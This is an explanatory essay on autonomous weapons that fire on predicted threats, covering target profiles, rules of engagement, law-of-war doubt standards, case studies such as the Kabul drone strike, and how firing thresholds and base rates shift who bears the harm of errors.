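# When autonomous weapons act on predicted threats: standards of certainty and who bears the risk of error

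## What does it mean for a weapon to act on a predicted threat?

A weapon acts on a predicted threat when it fires because a person or computer has estimated that an attack is coming, before it has begun. Armies have long let soldiers shoot first in such cases, under orders that contain a predicted-threat standard, a rule for how likely, near and serious an expected attack must be before they may use force against it. Weapons that find and strike targets by themselves now make part of that estimate, and sometimes all of it.

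Some warships, for example, carry a close-in gun such as the American Phalanx, a radar-guided cannon that fires very rapidly at missiles and aircraft a short distance from the ship. Suppose an aircraft is heading for the ship and does not answer the radio. The radar first has to detect it by separating its echo from waves, birds and noise. The crew or the software then classifies the echo as a missile, a fighter, an airliner or something else. Somebody still has to predict whether the aircraft will attack, since a fighter may be on patrol and an airliner may be off course. The next step is to decide whether the prediction is good enough to fire on, and the gun fires only after that decision.

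Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. The radar may track an airliner accurately while the crew mistakes it for a fighter, or the crew may correctly identify a fighter but wrongly predict that it will attack. The crew also has little time to check. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in 80 seconds, and a missile flying at the same speed arrives 20 seconds after the radar first detects it at 5 kilometres.

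### Autonomous weapons and target profiles

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (apply force to) targets without further action by an operator. This wording is almost unchanged from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call it the standard view because the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch, and many states and scholars hold some version of it.

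This definition doesn't require artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts close-in guns, landmines, the protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at tanks, and some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to strike). Some people find this far too broad. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the term for machines able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood also think the standard view is too broad for most purposes, but they would keep it as a base and add detail for each kind of weapon. The broad definition seems better for studying mistaken predictions, since a narrow one would leave out the guns and missile interceptors that already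 fire on predictions.

Governments needed more than a decade to agree on a description of autonomous weapons. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the 128 states in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons settled the basic elements on 4 September 2026. An earlier draft by the convention's expert group, the *Rolling text* (2025), clarified that a weapon does not stop being autonomous because a person set the parameters of its targets. The agreed wording, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers only lethal systems, those that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood doubt that this narrows the description much, because falling debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people.

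A weapon that selects its own targets needs a description of what to strike. *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by the British non-profit Article 36, examines these descriptions. A target profile is the set of conditions under which a system will apply force, such as a weight, a heat shape, the sound of a ship's engine or a radar signature. The weapon's sensors collect data, its software or mechanism compares the data with the profile, and a match triggers the strike. A person firing an ordinary artillery shell chooses where and when it will explode, whereas a person using a target profile chooses only a type of target, and the strike happens where and when something of that type arrives.

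The software in the ship's gun compares a flying object's speed, height and heading with a stored target profile. This single comparison replaces three of the crew's steps (classification, prediction of intent and decision). The profile contains no measure of intent. Its designers assumed in advance that anything matching it is attacking, and that assumption can be excellent in the open ocean but poor beside an airport.

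Pressure mines show how crude a profile can be. Article 36 describes an anti-personnel mine whose spring gives way under anything heavier than 10 kilograms, so a soldier, a child or a goat would set it off. An anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kilograms reacts to far fewer things, but a loaded farm cart may well trigger it.

Whoever switches on such a weapon is also making a prediction. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, observe that the decision to use force is made earlier and rests on assumptions about conditions at the moment of the strike. The user may not know the exact target, place or time. So the commander has to forecast everything that might match the target profile, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, before the software judges any object.

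### How much a person is involved

People usually distinguish between a human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the American categories.

A weapon is semi-autonomous when it has a human in the loop, meaning a person approves each target. The Department of Defense allows the operator to select a specific group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, but a whole model of aircraft is too general. A homing missile that steers itself after launch is still semi-autonomous if a person chose its target.

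An operator-supervised weapon, or one with a human on the loop, selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene after activation. One weapon can offer several of these modes, so whether a gun needs approval for each target may change during the same day.

The categories overlap, which causes confusion. The Department of Defense counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, whereas the Congressional Research Service uses "lethal autonomous weapon systems" only for weapons with the human out of the loop, and considers these not yet in widespread development. The ICRC uses a wider definition and finds that autonomous weapons are already in regular use, almost all under real-time supervision and most in places without civilians. The two claims about how common these weapons are are probably compatible,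 since they rest on different definitions.

Supervision is also more useful when the human on the loop has more time. With 80 seconds, an officer on the ship can repeat the radio call, check the civilian flight schedule and order the gun to hold. With 20 seconds, the officer is still on the loop but can do little more than decide whether to trust the display.

### Four kinds of prediction

An incoming munition is the easiest threat to predict. A shell has no pilot who might change his mind, and a system can calculate its point of impact from its track and speed. A guided missile's path is harder to extrapolate, but few harmless objects move like a missile. There are often only seconds to respond, but more time would add fairly little evidence because the track already provides most of it. The main remaining risk is that the system misclassifies a friendly or civilian aircraft as a missile.

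The driver or pilot of an approaching car or aircraft can still turn away. The vehicle's track shows where it will be in half a minute, but not what the person inside intends. US forces must infer what they call hostile intent from the vehicle's speed, route and response to warnings. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A driver who does not stop at a checkpoint may be an attacker, or may not have understood the signal. There may be seconds or several minutes to decide, and unlike with the shell, waiting does provide more information. A second warning may bring the car to a halt, but giving it also lets a real attacker come closer.

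The vehicle's type does not make the prediction reliable unless the vehicle is plainly military. In an example from the ICRC, a weapon meant to strike utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers would probably also react to similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A weapon set to recognize a type of enemy submarine is less likely to make this mistake, because merchant ships look and sound different.

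Deciding that a person is a fighter is a judgement about what they are or are doing now, used in place of a forecast of what they will do next. The evidence is their clothing, movements, associations and what they carry, all of which depend on context for their meaning. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he means to sell them for his own gain, but if he means to help the enemy he loses it for as long as he takes part in the hostilities. A sensor would record the same theft in either case. In another example, a soldier putting down his rifle to surrender may produce nearly the same sensor data as one about to shoulder it. The time available for the judgement ranges from days of surveillance before a planned strike to a second or two in a street. Even after days of surveillance, the judgement can quickly become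 out of date, since a fighter who has just been wounded or has just surrendered is no longer a lawful target.

The broadest prediction is that a state or a computer network is about to come under attack. Radar can track a shell, but this threat has to be inferred from troop movements, intercepted messages or unusual network traffic, which an opponent has every reason to hide or fake. Preparations for a military exercise can look very like preparations for an invasion. Mobilisation may leave weeks for analysis, whereas malicious code can do its damage in less than a second once it runs. The computer that sends the code may also belong to someone who knows nothing about it. Definitions written for guns and missiles do not necessarily cover cyber operations, and the Department of Defense expressly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities from its directive.

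### Three rules of the law of war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its rules on attacks apply even to a gun that only defends a ship, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The ICRC concludes that every strike by an autonomous weapon has to comply with those rules.

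Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and combatants gain it when they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and missiles meet this test more or less permanently, but a civilian object may meet it only briefly. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and has gone back to carrying ordinary passengers by the time the weapon strikes. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if doubt remains about that person's status.

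Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both are forecasts, and the attacker must make them reasonably with the information at hand. Civilian deaths that nobody could have foreseen therefore do not by themselves make an attack unlawful. The forecast is harder for an autonomous weapon because its user may not know who will be near the target, or when.

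Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that people who plan or decide on an attack must take to spare civilians. They include checking that the target is what it seems, choosing a weapon and a time of attack that reduce civilian harm, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. On the ship, the repeated radio call is a precaution. How many calls are feasible depends on how fast the aircraft is approaching and how much danger the crew must accept while waiting for an answer.

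There is a dispute over what these rules require when software makes the prediction, and Boulanin and colleagues set out two readings. On the first, the law is concerned with effects, and a force may combine people and machines however it likes as long as the results are lawful. On the second, the law also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. The ICRC holds the second view, and argues that a commander cannot hand the judgement of lawfulness to a machine process. A sufficiently accurate predictor could in principle meet the rules' requirements under the first reading, but under the second a person would still have to make those evaluations, however accurate the predictor was.

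### False alarms and misses

Any method of prediction can raise a false alarm, treating something harmless as a threat, or miss a real threat. Article 36 traces both errors to the target profile. If designers define it very narrowly, the weapon lets through a real missile that flies a little differently from the stored pattern, and if they define it crudely, the weapon fires at things nobody meant to hit.

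Misses tend to harm the weapon's users, while false alarms tend to harm people who had no say in deploying it. If the ship's gun misses a real missile, the crew suffers, along with anyone the ship was protecting. If it fires at an aircraft by mistake, the victims are the people on board and anyone below. At a checkpoint, a miss can kill soldiers, and a false alarm can kill a family in a car. A mistaken response to a supposed network attack may damage the computers of a hospital or a firm in a neutral country.

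The pattern has exceptions, and caution about firing does not always favour the innocent. An interceptor that guards a city protects mostly civilians, so its misses kill civilians, and a false alarm over a battlefield may lead a weapon to shoot down one of its user's own pilots.

The US Department of Defense acknowledges the trade-off, though only in the glossary of its policy. It defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The definition does not cover a failure to stop an incoming missile. Commanders must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", for which the glossary gives no figure, while still meeting the goals of the mission. They do not have to minimize the risk by never firing.

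## How sure must a soldier be that someone is about to attack?

Soldiers' orders give no figure for acceptable error either. An American soldier who expects an attack may fire first under a rule about "hostile intent", and the soldier or a nearby commander usually decides whether the rule applies. Most European armies give their troops less freedom to fire first. The law of war has its own rules for when it is unclear whether a target is a civilian, and human rights law sets a stricter test for police operations. All these standards rely on words such as "imminent" and "reasonable". People can interpret these words in each situation, but a weapon's designers would have to turn them into settings.

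### The American rule

The Standing Rules of Engagement are the default orders on the use of force for American troops outside the United States. The version that took effect on 13 June 2005 was still current in 2020, when the *Rules of Engagement* chapter of a handbook for US military lawyers described it. Much of the document is secret, but the definitions that govern self-defence are public.

A unit commander has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force already under way. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has chosen to protect. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, that would obstruct the mission, including the recovery of American personnel. Hostile acts are fairly easy to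 recognize, so most of the difficulty is in judging hostile intent, particularly whether a threat is "imminent".

Under the rules, troops judge imminence from all the facts they know at the time, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". This is sensible because a man burying a bomb beside a road at night may be hours away from killing anyone, and soldiers could hardly ever stop him if they had to wait until the explosion was seconds away. But the definition sets no time limit. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) quotes a US Army lawyer who had served in Afghanistan and Iraq as saying that, read literally, it "almost goes to infinity".

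The four earlier versions of the Standing Rules did not contain the sentence about immediacy. It was added after President George W. Bush widened the American doctrine on when the country may strike another state first, which is a separate question from when a soldier may shoot. Some officers and military lawyers thought soldiers gained nothing from the change. Major Eric Montalvo, a Marine Corps lawyer whose work the clinic draws on, argued that once an attack could be some way in the future, troops began to judge people by whether they looked like insurgents and paid less attention to what they were doing.

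The same 2005 document sets a stricter test for operations inside US territory. There, a person may count as an imminent threat if he can inflict death or serious injury and also demonstrates the intent to do so. The document gives no reason for the difference. An unarmed man who watches a convoy while talking on the phone might count as a threat under the overseas rule, but under the domestic rule soldiers would also need grounds to think he could hurt somebody.

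Troops may also fire on members of an armed group that a senior authority has declared hostile, even if they see no hostile act or hostile intent, unless those members are surrendering or are out of action through wounds or sickness. The soldiers then have to be sure that a person belongs to the group, but they don't have to predict whether he is about to attack.

### Testing intent at a checkpoint

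When an unknown car approaches, American troops follow an "escalation of force" procedure. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic describes a version with five steps: shout or signal, shock the driver with something non-lethal such as a dazzling laser, show the weapon, take a split second to reassess, and shoot. The steps warn the driver and also give the troops evidence for their decision, because they treat each ignored warning as a sign of intent. An Army lawyer told the clinic that if the car keeps speeding after a warning shot, the soldiers assume the driver has seen the shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose.

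This inference fails when drivers miss the warning or have a harmless reason for not stopping. The clinic's interviewees recalled drivers who had faulty brakes, had the radio on, were using a mobile phone, were not wearing their glasses, or were rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. One officer estimated that nine times out of ten, people who came too close "just weren't paying attention". His estimate covered everyone who triggered the procedure, most of whom presumably survived.

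The Army tried to slow down the decision to shoot. In a 2012 handbook, its Center for Army Lessons Learned advised troops to shoot if a threat is immediate and they have no alternative to force. If the threat is only imminent, they are still allowed to shoot but should pause to consider whether to do so.

### Narrower rules in Europe

NATO's rules of engagement define "imminent" much more narrowly, as "manifest, instant and overwhelming". But NATO's force in Afghanistan, the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), left self-defence to each country's own rules, so soldiers from two countries could lawfully reach different decisions about the same car.

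*When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) compares American, British, French and German practice in Afghanistan. Most European states base a soldier's right of self-defence on domestic law. Germany's criminal code, for instance, allows anyone to use force against a "present" unlawful attack. That description fits a man raising his rifle better than a man who may plant a bomb tonight. European troops could need separate authority under their rules of engagement to fire on the suspected bomber, and political or tactical restrictions often made that authority unavailable. Many soldiers also held back because they feared prosecution at home.

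A French commander described to Gaston the case of a shepherd who watches a convoy leave its base and talks on his phone, clearly reporting its position. The commander called this a hostile act but would not have given the order to shoot, though he thought many other international forces would have fired. The disagreement is over whether reporting a position is close enough to an attack. More certainty would not settle it, because everyone is already sure what the shepherd is doing.

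A legal system can also be strict about how near an attack must be and still be quite forgiving of mistakes about the danger. Under England's Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, a person who claims self-defence may rely on a mistaken belief about the danger if he genuinely held it, even if the mistake was unreasonable.

### *McCann* and the planners' mistakes

In March 1988 British special forces soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. The soldiers believed the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. None of the three had a gun or a detonator, and the car contained no explosives, although police later found a bomb the group had left in another car in Spain.

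Relatives took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which decided *McCann and Others v United Kingdom* in 1995. The European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force only where it is "absolutely necessary" for one of a few purposes, including defending people from unlawful violence. The judges accepted that the soldiers themselves had met this test. Force may be justified if it rests on an honest belief for which there are good reasons at the time, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. The judges thought a stricter test would place an unrealistic burden on officers and might lead to deaths.

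The court nevertheless found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life. The authorities had let the suspects travel into Gibraltar when they could have stopped them, and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. They had also presented a series of working hypotheses to the soldiers as certainties, which made it almost inevitable that the soldiers would shoot. The dissenting judges thought the majority was judging the operation with hindsight.

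Under the majority's reasoning, a person who fires because of a false prediction can be excused even when the state that supplied the prediction cannot. This seems to be the part of *McCann* most useful for judging weapons that act on other people's data, but it doesn't fully apply on a battlefield. *McCann* concerned a police operation in peacetime, whereas the law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants who pose no immediate danger to anyone.

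### What the law of war requires in case of doubt

International humanitarian law has no provision on a soldier's self-defence. Under that law, whether a soldier may attack someone depends on whether the person is a civilian and, if so, whether they are taking a direct part in the fighting at the moment of the attack. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I provides that a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship.

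Hardly anyone reads Article 50(1) literally, which would rule out an attack whenever the attacker had any doubt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, point out that states have always attacked some targets despite doubts, so the question is how much doubt is too much. The diplomats who drafted the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 did not settle this. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that the presumption should last until there were "reasonable grounds for supposing that he is about to commit a hostile act". The conference rejected this proposal, which would have written a predicted-threat standard into the treaty. An attempt to exempt buildings in the zone where opposing troops meet also failed. Its supporters had argued that the presumption would endanger soldiers there and that the soldiers would not respect it.

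Governments and expert bodies have since filled part of the gap. The United Kingdom applies the rule only when "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and says the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops. The Red Cross, in its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, tied the standard to what an attacker can reasonably find out, given the urgency and the harm a mistake would do to soldiers or civilians. The only firm agreement is on the minimum standard that an attacker may not act on speculation. The United States accepts this too, although it never joined the Protocol.

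Attackers also have to reduce doubt where they can, because verifying the target is one of the precautions Article 57 requires. An attacker with an hour to spare and a drone overhead therefore has to look again, even if the first look was fairly convincing.

The US Department of Defense changed its position on the presumption of civilian status in 2023. In the first edition of its Law of War Manual, in 2015, it had denied that customary law (the unwritten law that binds all states) contains any such presumption. It argued that the presumption would demand more certainty than war allows, and that enemies who hide among civilians would exploit it. Under the revision, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets,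 according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the West Point professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts criticize the change. They argue that the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian only in cases of doubt, whereas the new American text makes civilian status the starting point for every target. In their view, American soldiers would face a stricter rule than the treaty's own parties and might hesitate when they should shoot. They also cite the drafting history of Article 50(1), in which the delegates replaced "presumed" with "considered", apparently to avoid a formal legal presumption.

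The point about wording is weak. Schmitt and Schauss quote a commentary by three conference participants, which explains that "considered" means "presumed" in that sentence and that the change was not substantive. The complaint about the starting point is fairer, but its practical importance depends on how much information is enough to displace the presumption, which the Department of Defense did not specify. The Department added a footnote saying that courtroom rules of evidence do not govern combat, and it affirmed in its press release that commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. An analysis in Lawfare concluded that the revision would have limited impact and left its implementation unclear, which is nearly the opposite of what Nasu and Watts concluded.

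Claims of self-defence may also weaken these rules in practice. Military and civilian lawyers told Gaston that killings which soldiers justified as self-defence were harder to investigate, because investigators deferred to the soldiers' perception of the threat. If an army classes most of its shooting as self-defence, a strong presumption in its manual that people are civilians may protect few people.

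### Why the standards are not numbers

Three standards of certainty recur in orders and legal writing. American ground forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had to have "positive identification" of a target, which their orders defined as "reasonable certainty" that it was a legitimate military target. In 2013 the White House adopted a stricter standard for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, requiring "near certainty" both about the target and that no non-combatants would be hurt. The legal scholar Adil Haque proposes "reasonable belief" as the minimum for any attack on a person. He would require the evidence that the person is a lawful target to clearly outweigh the evidence that they are protected, and to be reliable enough to support a belief at all.

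"Near certainty" is stronger than "reasonable certainty", but neither phrase specifies a percentage, partly for legal reasons. Schmitt and Schauss think the law makes the required certainty depend on the situation, and that the term "positive identification" already misleads soldiers into expecting a fixed threshold. The same percentage could be far too low for a planned strike on a house and impossibly high for a sentry under attack.

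A percentage would also be hard to verify. A lieutenant's report that he is 90 per cent sure is meaningful only if people who report 90 per cent are right about nine times in ten, and checking this would require a record of their judgements and the outcomes. Armies have not published such a record for hostile intent. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic could not even find how many civilians had been killed through mistaken judgements of it.

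Without a number for how sure a soldier must be, nobody can tell whether two soldiers mean the same thing by the same words. Brigadier General Richard Gross, then the senior lawyer to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the clinic that hostile intent is "going to look different to everybody". A Marine lawyer said, "You know it when you see it." Software that computes a probability has to compare it with a threshold before firing, so an army that hands the judgement to such software has to choose that threshold.

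### How the required certainty varies with the stakes

Schmitt and Schauss, an international lawyer and a US Army lawyer, offer the most explicit account of how the standard moves. The more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as an inequality, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm)

V(effect) is the military value of what the attacker wants to achieve, and V(harm) is the weight of the harm to civilians if the target turns out to be protected. Each is multiplied by its probability, and those probabilities break down further:

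P(effect) = P(right target) × P(strike kills or damages it) × N

P(harm) = P(wrong target) × P(strike kills or damages it)

N stands for how closely the death or damage is connected to the effect the attacker wants. For example, killing an insurgent commander may paralyse his group, or a deputy may take over within hours.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the man in a building is 70 per cent likely to be the commander, a strike is 90 per cent likely to kill whoever is there, and N is 0.5. P(effect) is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.315, and P(harm) is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. The attack passes the test if the disruption is worth more than about 0.86 times the harm of killing the wrong man. If the suspect is instead a minor fighter whose death would do little to disrupt the group, N might be 0.1, and the disruption would have to be worth more than four times the harm. The attacker is equally sure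 of the man's identity in both cases, but only the strike on the commander might be lawful.

The formula also fits the intuition behind the hostile-intent rule. Schmitt and Schauss note that it is usually worth more to attack forces that are fighting you than forces that are retreating in disarray. An immediate threat therefore raises V(effect) and lowers the certainty the soldier needs.

They repeatedly warn against applying the formula mechanically, since nobody can measure the value of disrupting an enemy's command, and they leave the threshold to the reasonable commander. Even as a guide, though, the formula is uncomfortable because it can allow a strike when the man in the building is probably not the enemy commander. When he is only 30 per cent likely to be the commander, the strike still passes if the disruption is worth about five times the harm. The ban on speculation might not rule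 out the strike either, because a 30 per cent estimate can rest on solid evidence.

Haque's approach would forbid that strike, because the evidence would not clearly favour the conclusion that the man is a lawful target. Above this minimum, Haque varies the required certainty with the threat. In one of his examples, a soldier sees three armed men. If they are not threatening anyone, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents, which is Haque's highest level. If they seem about to attack roughly three people, "reasonably confident" is enough, and if they seem about to attack many more, "reasonable belief" is enough. Haque demands this much certainty because he thinks killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone who may kill an innocent person.

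Geoffrey Corn, another American law professor, borrows his levels of certainty from the constitutional law on police searches. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack enemy soldiers and equipment on a conventional battlefield. Attackers would need probable cause for objects normally in civilian use, and a preponderance of evidence for civilians who are taking part in the fighting. They would need something like clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets away from active hostilities.

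Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law, and that their own balance of military necessity against humanity is closer to what states do. They are probably right about what states do, but a presumption of civilian status looks odd if an attacker can overcome it by citing the target's value, which is not evidence of whether the person is a civilian. Haque's minimum preserves more of the protection that Article 50(1) appears to provide.

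### Mistakes in Iraq and Afghanistan

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic conducted about 50 interviews with serving troops, veterans who had deployed between 2001 and 2011, embedded journalists and other experts. It also examined public military documents and casualty figures. It focused on three kinds of operation in which troops often have to judge hostile intent: stopping vehicles and people near checkpoints and convoys (escalation of force), searching homes, and air strikes. The UN mission in Afghanistan counted 2,050 civilian deaths in such operations from 2008 to 2013, of which air strikes caused 1,513, searches 332 and escalation of force 205. This was about 70 per cent of the 2,931 civilian deaths the mission attributed to the Afghan government and its international allies. Insurgents killed more civilians than the government and its allies combined.

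Mistaken judgements of hostile intent could have caused some of the 2,050 deaths, but we don't know how many, because the UN did not separate those cases from others, such as a planned strike that hit a neighbour's house. The US military has better evidence on causes. In 2013 its Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis office found that the misidentification of civilians was the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and that it often stemmed from wrong perceptions of hostile intent.

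Gaston drew on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers, and reached similar conclusions about American practice. But the two studies are not fully independent. Some of her interviews came from the clinic's 2012 project, and both studies quote an investigator, probably the same person, who called hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties. Her cases still show how a wide rule works. US soldiers in Helmand shot a man crossing a river with a yellow jerry can because insurgents made bombs from such cans. He had no weapon and no bomb-making materials. In night raids, troops shot people who ran away, on the theory that they were manoeuvring. A former senior US commander argued that a woman who shines a light on soldiers breaking into her home shows hostile intent, because she is "illuminating me to the enemy".

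Civilian deaths fell when commanders gave stricter guidance. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who led the international force in Afghanistan (ISAF), ordered leaders to limit air strikes on residential areas. Deaths from air strikes fell from 552 in 2008 to 359 in 2009, even though the force was growing. Deaths at checkpoints and convoys had been around 40 a year and dropped to 14 in 2012, the year ISAF issued new procedures. They rose to 31 in 2013, with most caused by Afghan forces. The UN credited the guidance with part of the improvement, but its figures were not adjusted for the number of operations, and later declines came as the war was shrinking. Commanders also did not change the definition of hostile intent, at least in the public parts of their orders. The record is therefore decent evidence that restraint and training reduce civilian deaths, but weaker evidence that rewriting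 the definition would.

### Uruzgan and Kabul

Two air strikes show that more time does not always bring more accuracy. On 21 February 2010, a US special forces team was operating near a village in Uruzgan province when a drone crew in Nevada spotted three vehicles nearby and followed them for more than three hours. Analysts watching the same video in Florida reported possible children among the passengers, but the crew played this down. The ground commander concluded that the vehicles carried fighters preparing to attack his men, and helicopters fired on the vehicles. By then they were about 12 kilometres from the team and moving farther away. The strike killed between 15 and 23 civilians, depending on the count.

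Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US military, found that the ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He blamed command posts that failed to pass on evidence that the vehicles were harmless, and "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the drone crew. The loose definition of imminence also mattered, because a convoy driving in the other direction could hardly have met a rule that required the threatened attack to be "instant".

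On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces were expecting another attack. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla and followed one around the city for about eight hours. They saw men load containers into the car and thought the containers held explosives. A drone then destroyed the car in a courtyard, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers most likely held water.

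General Kenneth McKenzie, head of US Central Command, said afterwards that his forces had acted on a standard of "reasonable certainty". Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike for the Air Force, found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs). He recommended that someone in the room be assigned to challenge the prevailing view.

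The observers in Uruzgan and Kabul had hours in which they could have found an innocent explanation, but they spent much of that time fitting new details into the story they had started with. Stricter wording in the standard might have helped little in Kabul, because people who sincerely believe they are tracking a car bomb can also talk themselves into near certainty. Said's recommendation looks more promising because it addresses how the belief forms.

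### The case for a wider rule

Many soldiers reply that narrow rules get troops killed. One British soldier told Gaston that limits on self-defence created "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Another complained of having to fight with "one hand tied behind their backs". A suicide bomber looks like an ordinary driver until the last few seconds, and someone who guides an ambush by phone may never hold a weapon. If soldiers have to wait for unmistakable proof, some of them will be attacked before they get it.

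Narrow rules can also leave civilians without protection. A human rights investigator told Gaston that in the Central African Republic in 2013 and 2014, French troops had arrived to prevent further violence but could do very little under their orders. Armed gangs knew this and sometimes threw pieces of their victims' flesh at the soldiers to taunt them. Gaston concludes that European states with a narrow right of self-defence should make it easier for their troops to respond to indirect threats. She also thinks the American reading needs firmer limits.

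The argument that holding fire endangers soldiers is credible, but the size of the danger is unknown. Neither Gaston nor the Harvard clinic counts the troops who died because they held their fire, so there is no matching figure to compare with the civilian deaths. McChrystal thought the comparison was incomplete in any case, because civilian deaths could turn tactical victories into strategic defeats. A count of soldiers' deaths also would not settle the moral question of how much danger a soldier ought to accept for a stranger's sake.

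The dispute has revived in Washington. At a news conference on 2 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the American air campaign in Iran was free of "stupid rules of engagement" and added that "we don't waste time, or lives", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating*. He did not say which rules he meant in the passages the magazine printed. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) warns that such rules must always comply with the law of war, and criticizes Hegseth for removing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm.

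Hegseth wanted to free troops from restrictions, but when he asked some of their commanders in early 2025 about cutting the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme, none supported abolishing it, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, wanted to keep all 16 of its civilian-protection staff. A memo warned that cuts there would make lethal operations less efficient by raising the risk of misidentifying targets. Hegseth reduced the programme to a handful of people, though ProPublica reported that the Pentagon might soon restore part of it.

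## How does the choice of a firing threshold decide who is harmed by mistake?

A firing threshold is the estimated probability of a threat above which a weapon or its operator may fire. With the same sensor and software, lowering the threshold leads to fewer missed threats but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies this trade-off for an imaginary alliance of four states that vote on whether to retaliate after an apparent attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state votes to retaliate 90% of the time when the attack is real, and 20% of the time when it was an accident or somebody else's doing. Aambø's formula then gives these results:

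| Votes needed to retaliate | Real attacks answered | Other incidents answered by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 59% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 18% |
| 3 | 94.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 0.2% |

The four states judge equally well in every row. If one vote is enough, the alliance retaliates in more than half of harmless incidents. If all four must agree, it fails to respond to a third of real attacks.

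Aambø scores each rule by subtracting the third column from the second. By that measure, a simple majority was usually best in his simulations, as it is here with three votes. But the measure ignores how often real attacks happen. If only 10 of 10,000 incidents were real attacks, the three-vote rule would respond to nine or ten of them and retaliate by mistake about 270 times.

### Why most alarms can be false

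The share of real threats among everything a system examines is called the base rate. Suppose an air-defence system examines 10,000 objects and 10 of them are hostile, a base rate of 0.1%. Its detector is right 99% of the time about hostile objects and 99% of the time about harmless ones. It therefore raises

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms

9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 false alarms

Only 9.9 of the 109.8 alarms are true, so an alarm is right about 9% of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer without counting objects:

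P(hostile if alarm) = P(alarm if hostile) × P(hostile) / P(alarm)

= (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

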